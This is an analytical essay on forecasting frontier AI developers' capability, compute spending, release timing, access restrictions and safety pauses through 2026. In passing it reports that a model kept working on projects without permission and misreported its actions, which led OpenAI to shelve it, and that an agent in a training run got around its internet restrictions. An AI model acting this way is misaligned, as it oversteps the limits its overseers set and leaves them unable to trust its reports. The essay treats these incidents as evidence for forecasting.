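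Frontier capability is the level reached by the most capable developer, so one company can't lower it by stopping but can raise it alone. Suppose four developers start level and their progress over the next year varies independently, following a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The average of the four has a standard deviation of 0.50σ, but the best of the four has a standard deviation of 0.70σ. A forecaster of frontier capability should therefore worry less about one company pausing than about one company finding something new.

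### When several developers stop

The replacement argument fails if the rivals stop too. The next model on Lee's list is GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, at 162. If Anthropic had stopped alongside OpenAI in September, the gap to the next company would probably have been at least four points, or about 15 weeks.

Suppose each of four developers has a 10 per cent chance of stopping in a given year. If their choices are independent, the chance that all four stop is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Now suppose that one percentage point of each developer's risk comes from something that would stop them all, such as a government order. Each developer's chance of stopping is still 10 per cent, but the chance that all four stop is now about 1 per cent, a hundred times higher. A correlation that makes little difference in an ordinary year can therefore largely determine the chance that every developer stops.

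An American order would leave foreign developers free to continue. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. If Chinese developers kept their pace, the frontier would stop advancing for about seven months. The delay could be longer if their progress depends partly on learning from American models.

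If the companies that keep their models' weights private all stopped, developers who publish theirs could take over. Epoch AI estimates that these open-weight models have been four months behind since January 2026, but also that they are 8 points behind. At 14 points a year, closing that gap would take nearly seven months, so the four-month estimate may be too low. If an order covered every developer, no one would be left to close the gap, and the past trend couldn't be used to predict how long it would last.

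### Decisions too rare to fit

Small numbers cause a different problem when the forecast is about the decisions themselves. Suppose a forecaster has watched three developers for five years and seen no pause. A line fitted to those 15 developer-years, each with a count of zero, predicts zero pauses forever. A log-linear trend can't be fitted at all, because zero has no logarithm.

The forecaster can still ask which pause rates are compatible with the record. If each developer has a chance p of pausing in any year, and the years are independent, the chance of seeing none in 15 is (1 − p)¹⁵. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the record doesn't rule out at 95 per cent confidence:

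p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 18 per cent

If each developer's chance of pausing in a given year is at the upper limit of about 18 per cent, the chance that at least one of four developers pauses next year is 55 per cent. If the rate is 1 per cent, which fits a record without pauses even better, the chance is 4 per cent. Lowering the upper limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 developer-years without a pause, or 75 years for four companies.

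The limit depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the three companies always made the same choice, the forecaster would have only five independent observations, one per year, and the limit would rise to 45 per cent. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, although developers presumably have more reason to pause as their models become more dangerous.

By late 2026 the real record did include pauses, but a first pause still leaves the yearly rate very uncertain. One pause in 15 independent developer-years is compatible with yearly rates from about 0.3 to 28 per cent (90 per cent interval). A forecaster who needs a single number could use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary pause and one imaginary year without a pause to the data. With no pauses in 15 developer-years, it gives 1/17, or about 6 per cent. The rule treats every possible rate as equally likely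 beforehand, and with so few years of data that assumption strongly affects the result.

### Finding the sign of ρ

For spending or compute, a forecaster could estimate ρ from how the companies' growth rates move together. With four companies, and therefore six pairs, about 18 quarters of data would usually be enough to distinguish a true average correlation of −0.2 from zero, provided that the quarters were independent and the relationship stayed the same. But outsiders would need quarterly figures for each company, and some companies keep theirs private.

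Pauses need a different test because a common cause can look like imitation. Two developers that stop after the same security scare may not have copied each other. A better test is a case where one company stops for a reason of its own, such as a failed training run, when its rivals already have launches planned. The rivals are imitating it if they postpone those launches, and replacing it if they keep their dates or bring them forward.

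Suppose a developer postpones a launch in 20 per cent of ordinary quarters, and researchers find ten such stops with three rivals each. If the stops had no effect on rivals, about six of the 30 rivals should postpone a launch. Eleven or more postponements would be good evidence of imitation, and two or fewer would be good evidence of replacement. Because rivals watch one another, their 30 responses would contain less information than 30 independent ones. Researchers would also need the companies' internal launch dates from before each stop. The answer may differ by decision, since a company could copy a rival's safety pause but treat a rival's cancelled data centre as a chance to buy chips.

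## Whether spending and compute follow a trend

Trend extrapolation should predict developers' spending on chips and data centres better than it predicts their other decisions. Companies order the hardware a year or more before they use it, often under contracts that are hard to leave, so they have already made many of next year's spending decisions. If extrapolation fails for spending, it probably won't work for releases or pauses either.

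### From the budget to the training run

A developer starts with money from customers, investors or lenders. It orders chips or rents them from a cloud company. Someone also has to secure land and electricity and build the data centre. The developer can train a large model only once enough machines are running.

Anthropic usually books most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). It also orders some capacity much further ahead. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), which relays a Fortune report, describes contracts of one to 20 years and reserved capacity that should arrive between 2028 and 2031. Electricity shortages can delay all of this capacity. In September, Tom Brown, who runs computing at Anthropic, complained of a "huge shortage of the power and labour"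 that AI needs, according to Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion*.

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing show that such orders are firm. By 10 November it had committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 (Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026)). Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) gives the terms of the main cloud contracts.

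| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Until April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | From November 2026 | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Until 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from March 2027 |

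According to Mint's *Explained*, Anthropic must pay the difference if it uses less than the minimum in its Amazon contract, so it would still owe $30 billion if it used only $80 billion of capacity. Some other commitments are less binding. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic disclosed on 2 November, or 24 per cent, is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval.

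Chip leases spread the cost of a default among several companies. In one $63 billion deal, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the gap between 72.5 per cent of the outstanding amount and whatever the equipment sells for (UA.News, *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, 2026). If $10 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $4 billion, Broadcom would pay $3.25 billion and the lenders would lose $2.75 billion. The sale price might well be low, because fewer customers can use these specialised chips than can use Nvidia's.

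These contracts would probably be less binding than they look if demand fell, which is when their firmness matters most. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can mostly cut their usage or leave at short notice. A fall in demand could therefore leave Anthropic unable to pay. Amazon could then insist on its minimum, but it has invested $13 billion in Anthropic and would damage that investment by pushing the company into bankruptcy, so it might prefer to renegotiate.

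The commitments also limit spending cuts much more than they limit increases. When demand exceeded Anthropic's capacity in the third quarter of 2026, the company bought another $5 billion of computing at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under its long-term contracts. A forecaster can therefore treat signed contracts as a rough minimum for next year's spending, but needs another method to estimate how much more the company will spend.

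### What the four largest builders spend

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta build much of the computing capacity that AI developers use, including developers at Google and Meta themselves. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) implies that the four companies' capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) came to about $250 billion in 2024. A Tom's Hardware article on their 2026 plans puts the 2025 total at about $410 billion. Fitzgerald also tracks how the companies' spending guidance for 2026 changed.

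| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | $640bn or more | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

Spending grew by a factor of 1.64 between 2024 and 2025. Another year of growth at that rate would bring it to about $670 billion in 2026, roughly 8 per cent below the middle of the October range. The January guidance was further from that midpoint. So far, a crude trend line has predicted 2026 spending slightly better than the plans of the people who control the budgets, although the final figures aren't in.

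Meta's own numbers give a similar result. It spent $39.2 billion in 2024 and $72.2 billion in 2025, and repeating that growth gives about $133 billion for 2026. That is near the top of the range Meta gave in January and just below the bottom of the range it gave in October. If Meta spends the full $145 billion, the forecast will be 8 per cent too low.

I would not put much weight on this success, because two values contain only one yearly change, which is not enough to estimate how much growth varies.

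Meta is also an example of the same method failing. Its annual results show that capital expenditure fell from about $32 billion in 2022 to $28 billion in 2023, when the company was cutting costs. Extending that decline would have given a forecast of about $25 billion for 2024, but Meta spent $39.2 billion. It made both the cut and the later increase despite having placed orders years ahead.

In late October 2026, the four companies lost about $900 billion in market value in a single day after reporting their results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). They still largely kept their spending plans (The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026)). Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald attributes this to late deliveries of capacity from other companies.

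However, the source of the money is changing. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had $36.4 billion left after capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2025 and were short by $45.2 billion a year later. Alphabet now plans to raise $85 billion by selling securities, and Meta $95 billion. These companies paid for past growth mostly out of their own profits, so that growth is weaker evidence about spending that outside investors must agree to fund.

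If the four companies' spending keeps growing at its average rate since 2024, it will reach about $1.25 trillion in 2027. Fitzgerald expects about $1 trillion unless the industry deliberately slows down. The companies have promised only that spending will rise. SpaceX, which runs the Colossus data centres, plans to increase its spending from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, a larger increase than anyone would have forecast from the other companies' trend.

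### Announced totals

Forecasters should be more careful with headline commitments than with money already spent. OpenAI launched its Stargate data-centre project in January 2025 with plans to spend $500 billion over four years. That November its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was giving investors a target of roughly $600 billion by 2030. These totals cover different periods and probably different costs, so the drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion isn't simply a spending cut. A curve fitted to the three totals would mostly reflect changes in what OpenAI chose to count.

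Anthropic's October filing listed agreements worth $417 billion as of the end of 2025, and a week later the company disclosed a total of $895.4 billion. New contracts explain part of the increase, but the two figures also differ in date and in what they include. The larger figure still leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments that have no fixed dollar commitment, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

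### GPT-5 and the training run that shrank

A binding contract determines what a developer pays, but not how it uses the computing capacity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for developers to slow the pace of AI progress, and two months later his company disclosed $900.9 billion in commitments. Anthropic runs its computing as one shared pool, and serving customers took at most 27 per cent of its computing bill in the first half of 2026 (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026)). Customers wanted more than it could supply, so Anthropic could move capacity from research to customers, slow its model development considerably and still pay its bills.

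OpenAI departed sharply from its compute trend with GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to continue the pattern. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than that of its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, though the exact figures are uncertain.

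The explanation lies in the two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from a huge body of data. In post-training, the developer refines it, for example by having it practise solving problems. Developers previously used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to make post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods could cut the pre-training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold.

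In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now reach the same level with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and gained from both the methods and the scale, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Post-training a larger model takes more experiments and more specially prepared data, and OpenAI was under pressure from rivals. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as a disaster. If so, a forecaster needed to know how OpenAI would respond to a competitor, which the trend in past training runs could not show. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful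 tasks.

Most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, and GPT-5 was an extreme case of this pattern. The compute used for the very largest runs was growing fivefold a year, a rate that compounds to about 56-fold over the same period. A forecaster who used the largest runs to estimate the compute behind the best models would have greatly overestimated it.

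The case for extrapolation holds for total research compute but fails for the size of a particular training run, which a company can change within months. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's research and development spending on compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. It also found that most of the company's 2024 compute went to experiments (Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*). OpenAI kept increasing the total while it changed the split between experiments and final training.

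*Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, an earlier forecast, predicted that limits on land, energy and construction time would cause a slowdown. The trend broke one model sooner than that, and for a different reason.

Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute after GPT-4.5 to be temporary. Post-training compute was growing by as much as tenfold every four months, and at that rate a $2 million post-training run would become a $200 million one in eight months, as much as pre-training had cost. Developers would then have no cheap stage left to expand, so GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. This kind of forecast is better than extrapolating a trend alone because it identifies the limit that should end the drop. Checking it would require figures for GPT-6's training run.

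### Redrawing the line when compute slows

Conditional extrapolation ties a trend to a cause and changes the forecast if the cause changes. The clearest example for AI is *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, which connects METR's time horizon to the compute a developer uses for research. More compute helps directly, through larger training runs, and indirectly, through experiments that lead to better algorithms. If both kinds grow together, the model gives a simple rule:

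future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) · future compute growth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the horizon is 10 hours and doubles every six months, and that the growth rate of compute, measured in logarithms, halves after one year.

| Horizon to reach | If compute growth continues | If it halves after month 12 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | Month 12 | Month 12 | None |
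| 160 hours | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 months |
| 640 hours | Month 36 | Month 60 | 24 months |

The delay is greater for longer target time horizons because more of the remaining doublings happen at the slower rate. Requiring higher reliability also increases the delay, since a model's 80 per cent horizon is shorter than its 50 per cent horizon and so has more doublings left when the slowdown starts.

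The paper applies the rule to OpenAI's 2025 projection of its compute spending, which keeps up with the past trend until about 2028 and then falls behind. Under this projection, a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 per cent reliability the delay is seven years.

As a check, the researchers compared smaller and larger models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family had much the same training but used different amounts of compute. The horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, though it flattened somewhat at the top. The researchers call this consistent with their theory but not decisive.

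The forecast could be wrong for three reasons. First, the basic rule assumes that experiments and final training keep steady shares of the total, but GPT-5 shows that a developer can change them. Second, the rule uses the average ratio between horizon growth and compute growth from 2018 to 2025, which may be too low for the years ahead if the faster progress since 2024 came from better training methods. Third, the conversion from dollars to compute assumes that chips keep getting cheaper at the old rate. Anthropic has been paying extra for capacity at short notice, and competition for the same machines can raise prices, so spending can grow faster than compute.

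The method's main advantage is that these assumptions are visible. When OpenAI revises its plans, a forecaster can enter the new path and get a new date, whereas a plain trend line would not change until any resulting slowdown appeared in the data.

### Breaks from outside the industry

Governments and grid operators can keep a developer from adding compute even when it has the money and wants to spend it. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. A forecast of Chinese purchases based on earlier orders would have failed, and studying the buyers' budgets wouldn't have helped. Total worldwide purchases were less vulnerable to the restrictions, because a manufacturer that can't sell a scarce chip in one country can usually sell it in another.

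Electricity is harder to redirect. On 18 June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026)). Texas, whose main grid largely falls outside that authority, paused data-centre approvals in August. The four big companies' spending guidance for 2026 barely changed between July and October, but this is weak evidence that the pause was harmless, because a project delayed in August would have spent most of its money in later years.

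Developers are already trying to get around the limits. Anthropic has promised to pay for the grid upgrades its data centres need, and Observer cites a Financial Times report of a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators. A forecaster therefore has to estimate both the chance of a new restriction and how much of it companies can avoid. Building more large data centres also makes restrictions more likely, because they compete with households and other businesses for electricity. I think this is the strongest reason to expect spending to fall below its trend eventually, although it doesn't help much in predicting when.

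### A funding downturn as a test

The companies have built most of this capacity while money was easy to raise, so their record doesn't show how binding their commitments would be in a serious downturn. Before one starts, researchers could list the industry's projects and sort them by whether they are under construction, only contracted, or only announced. They could then count how many in each group are finished on schedule over the next 18 months.

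Wohlstetter found that estimates of Soviet missile launchers held up only for those already under construction. If AI follows the same pattern, most half-built data centres will open even as new orders collapse. If builders abandon half-finished sites, or suppliers quickly waive the minimum payments, money and hardware constrain developers much less than extrapolators believe.

The SpaceX contract offers a smaller test sooner. From March 2027, Anthropic can end it on 90 days' notice, while its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft continue. If Anthropic's revenue falls short and it cancels the SpaceX contract but pays the other companies in full, the contract terms will have predicted its behaviour better than the spending trend. Sarma and colleagues recommend tying forecasts to observable events that trigger a reassessment, and notice of cancellation would be a good one. Researchers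 would also need to know how Anthropic divides its remaining compute, because it could honour every contract and still train fewer models.

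## Whether trends predicted releases, restrictions and pauses

Leaving a data-centre contract can cost a developer billions of dollars, but moving a launch date costs much less. Releases, restrictions and pauses are therefore a harder test of trend extrapolation than spending. A fair test uses only information available the day before each decision and counts launches that came on time as well as surprises.

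### Release rhythm

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, with four other numbered models in between. The five gaps between releases average 53 days, so a forecaster who projected that average forward would have expected the next flagship on about 26 October.

OpenAI's plan was very close to this forecast. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), but on 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved the model because of what it found in internal tests. The forecast therefore matched OpenAI's plan but not its eventual decision. Even the match with the plan is modest evidence, since any average gap between 28 and 58 days would have given a date in October.

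The size of the forecast's error is also debatable, because OpenAI kept releasing other models. It lists three launches of new GPT-6 models between Astra and the end of October, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November.

| What counts as the next release | Model | Date | Compared with 26 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new GPT-6 model | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | 34 days early |
| The first model with a new version number | GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 27 days early |
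| The second GPT-6.1 model | GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October | Same day |
| The next top model | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 22 days late |

OpenAI released Terra on the exact day forecast, but built it for fast computer use at scale, and nobody had a reason in advance to count Terra and ignore Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the new Astra as the company's frontier model for the hardest projects, which makes it the natural successor to earlier flagships. If Astra is the release that counts, the forecast was about three weeks too early.

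The forecast also depends on how many earlier models the forecaster counts. The average gap is the time from the first model to the last divided by the number of gaps, so it depends on how many models came in between but not on their dates. A forecaster who left out one of those models, perhaps because it was mainly for coding, would have had four gaps averaging about 66 days and expected the next flagship on 8 November.

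OpenAI took 77 days to get from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 and 75 days to follow GPT-6 Astra with another flagship. It cancelled a model during the 75-day gap, but no one could have told that from the release dates alone.

The same method gives mixed results for other flagships of 2026. Each forecast in the table uses the average of the earlier gaps in the same model family. The OpenAI series starts with GPT-5.2, the Opus series with Opus 4.5 and the Fable series with Fable 5.

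| Model | Earlier gaps | Expected | Released | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One, of 73 days | 19 April | 16 April | 3 days early |
| GPT-5.6 | Three, averaging 44 days | 6 June | 9 July | 33 days late |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four, averaging 53 days | 31 August | 3 September | 3 days late |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | One, of 84 days | 24 November | 9 November | 15 days early |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Five, averaging 53 days | 26 October | 17 November | 22 days late |

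Two of the five forecasts were within a week of the actual release date, and the average miss was about 15 days. That is accurate enough to predict the season of a flagship release and often the month. But all five models belong to families that the company continued, so the table leaves out the cases where extrapolating from past release timing fails completely.

### Plans that changed

Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to United Daily News's *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (2026), although its cheaper Flash models had reached version 3.8. A forecaster who extended the series of Pro releases would have predicted a date for a model that never came out. Google moved on to Gemini 4 and, as TecAdmin notes, dropped the Pro and Flash names. A question about whether Google would release Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026 would presumably resolve as No, even though Google's customers got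 stronger models. The case is therefore a poor example of restraint, and it shows the risk of naming a specific product in a forecasting question.

OpenAI's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra had more to do with safety. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. In some tests it carried on with a project without asking for permission. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had improved on what Jain called laziness, the tendency to stop trying when a task gets hard. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

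A capability trend could hardly have shown this trade-off. A more persistent model finishes longer tasks, which raises its time horizon, but the same persistence may have contributed to OpenAI's decision not to sell it. A forecaster would have needed the results of behavioural tests, which only OpenAI had.

For three years, Meta consistently released its Llama models with open weights, which let anyone download and run them. Extrapolating from that record would have failed as soon as Meta started a new family of models. Muse Spark, which replaced Llama in April 2026, did not have open weights. In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer with open weights, as Hindustan Times reported in *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*. A forecaster who expected Meta to repeat its last choice would have missed both changes.

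These cases are easier to remember than launches that went ahead. Amar Ujala counted 44 launches, and the known cases in which one of the same four companies dropped or delayed a model in 2026 include GPT-6.1 Astra, Gemini 3.5 Pro and a Muse model that Meta held back over safety concerns. If those were the only three, a forecaster who always expected a planned model to ship on time would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because companies don't have to disclose models they cancel before announcing them.

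### Who gets access

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, at the time the most capable model that METR had measured. A forecaster extending a capability curve might have expected a model of about that strength. Extending Anthropic's past behaviour, however, would have wrongly predicted general sale, because the company had sold its earlier flagships that way. The nearest precedent was from 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse.

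Restrictions soon became common. In September OpenAI limited Astra's full cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of testers (Axios described the plan in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). At the end of that month Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted initial access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). By November a forecaster could have used the simple rule that companies give their strongest cybersecurity capabilities to vetted customers first. The rule would have held for both Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber.

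The first restriction was a surprise, but later ones were fairly easy to predict from precedent. This is a kind of extrapolation that uses a base rate instead of a fitted curve, and it worked within about six months of the first case.

The rule is less useful for predicting the terms of a release. Anthropic first restricted a whole model. By November it was restricting only Mythos 5.2 and selling the same underlying model to everyone as Fable 5.2. A question that asked only whether Anthropic would restrict its most capable model in November could defensibly have been answered yes or no.

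### Safety policies as triggers

Developers' safety policies offer a way to get from a capability curve to a yes-or-no choice. A typical policy names a level of capability and the safeguards the company must have in place once a model reaches it. If x0 is the current value of a measure, d is its doubling time and T is the threshold, the extended line reaches the threshold after:

time to trigger = d · log2(T / x0)

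Suppose, with invented numbers, that the measure stands at 10 and doubles every six months, and the policy sets the threshold at 80. The trend reaches 80 after three doublings, so the trigger date is month 18. If the company raises the threshold to 160, the date moves to month 24, although nothing about the technology has changed.

The forecaster then needs two more estimates. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a model crosses the threshold by the deadline, a 70 per cent chance that the rule is still in force when it does, and an 80 per cent chance that the company follows the rule. The chance of a restriction through this route is 0.9 · 0.7 · 0.8, or about 50 per cent. Better capability data can improve only the first estimate. The second probability may fall as the threshold gets closer, because a rule starts to burden the company only when it is about to apply. Lucas raised the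 same problem about using old estimates to predict behaviour under new policies, except that here the same company writes the policy and acts under it.

OpenAI's thresholds have mostly led to safeguards. GPT-5.3-Codex, launched on 5 February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity at launch. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the next level, "Critical", and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level, and it began the rollout two days later. Forecasters could not have extrapolated a trend from one earlier threshold crossing, but OpenAI's warning gave them 25 days' notice of the confirmation.

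OpenAI then released models at the same level in two different ways. In September it gave Astra to a limited set of organisations first and to paying ChatGPT users in the following days. Both GPT-6.2 models also count as Critical in cybersecurity, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), yet paying users got them on the day of the announcement. OpenAI may have had better safeguards by then, but a forecaster could not have predicted the kind of rollout from the level alone.

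InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is also OpenAI's first public model at the High level for AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up the development of new AI). Many forecasters watch this threshold closely. OpenAI widened its monitoring, made its filters stricter and released the model, so a forecast that reaching the threshold would lead to a pause would have been wrong.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A forecaster who had extended a capability trend to the old policy's threshold would have had to redo the forecast.

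The new condition is also harder to forecast. The old one depended on Anthropic's models and safeguards, while the new one also depends on how far behind its rivals are. Small errors matter more when a forecaster subtracts one curve from another. If Anthropic's model scores 165 on an index and its rival's scores 162, each with an error of 2 points either way, the lead could be anything from −1 to 7. Anthropic also judges what counts as "significant".

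After the rewrite, Anthropic was under less obligation to pause than at the start of the year, but it still did so. By the end of August it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and in November it postponed the pretraining of its next model. Anyone who took the rewrite as a sign that the company had stopped pausing would have been wrong.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI announced the first of its two main pauses on 18 August, after a security incident involving an unreleased model. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, says that for two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks) aimed at deployment. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

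There had been no pauses before August, so even the day before that month's pause, a trend line would have predicted none. But the pause barely affected the timing of releases. GPT-6 Astra came out 16 days after the pause was announced and only three days later than the earlier gaps between releases implied. Astra might have come out sooner without the pause, but outsiders comparing release dates would not have noticed a delay. Extrapolators likewise claim that such decisions barely affect the aggregate trend.

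The second pause began on 20 September, when OpenAI found that an agent in a training run had got around its internet restrictions. By 25 September the company had announced that it was halting other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's later statement that reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October.

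OpenAI disclosed only on 23 October that it had resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders didn't know for about five days that the pause had started, or for 22 days that it had ended. Someone recording pauses from news reports alone would have thought on 22 October that this one was still going after more than a month. Events forced OpenAI to start the pause, but its end was what intelligence analysts call a secret, a fact that exists but is hidden from outsiders.

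Counting past pauses would have underestimated the chance of this second one. After the first, a forecaster might have counted one pause in 16 developer-years. Laplace's rule of succession then gives 2/18, or 11 per cent a year for each developer, which is about 4 per cent for four developers over the next five weeks. OpenAI paused again after 33 days, and Anthropic had disclosed a pause on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Pauses cluster because one problem can cause several, so the first should raise a forecaster's estimate by much more than the counting rule does.

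Anthropic later postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to an essay by Dario Amodei dated 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the essay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain a trained model. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

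This is the hardest case to predict, whether by extrapolating trends or by watching only for incidents. A forecaster who had learned from August and September that pauses follow security failures would have seen no reason to expect a pause here.

The six-week delay should have little direct effect on capability. At the rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, six weeks of progress is worth about 1.6 points. Amodei nevertheless calls the delay very substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. With gaps that short, six weeks can decide which company is ahead, even if it is hard to see on a chart that covers years.

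Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). This change could last longer than the delay. Postponing a training run sets back later progress by a fixed amount, but having fewer staff working on capabilities could lower the rate of progress. If, for illustration, the rate fell by 10 per cent for a year, the loss would be about 1.4 points, nearly as much as the loss from the delay. However, alignment work may also make models more useful.

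The two gaps between Anthropic's Fable models average about 76 days. Extrapolating from them puts the next one near 24 January 2027, a forecast that can't be checked yet. A model whose pretraining starts in January can't be ready by then, but Anthropic could still release an improved version of its current generation. If it does so on time, the trend will have held despite the delay. If the next Fable model arrives in March or later, the delay may have affected more than Anthropic announced.

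### How rivals responded

On 12 September, Amodei first called on the industry to slow down. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside each company, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, while Elon Musk of xAI posted his support, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

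OpenAI matched the commitment that does the least to slow a company down. A company can let evaluators in and keep its launch dates, though they may find problems that lead to delays. No frontier developer had to give up a product to support the call, and Anthropic itself released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later.

On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg publicly implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He cited Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns as evidence of responsible behaviour (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). A forecaster who inferred Meta's behaviour from his view of a slowdown would have been wrong, as would one who relied on Anthropic's policy.

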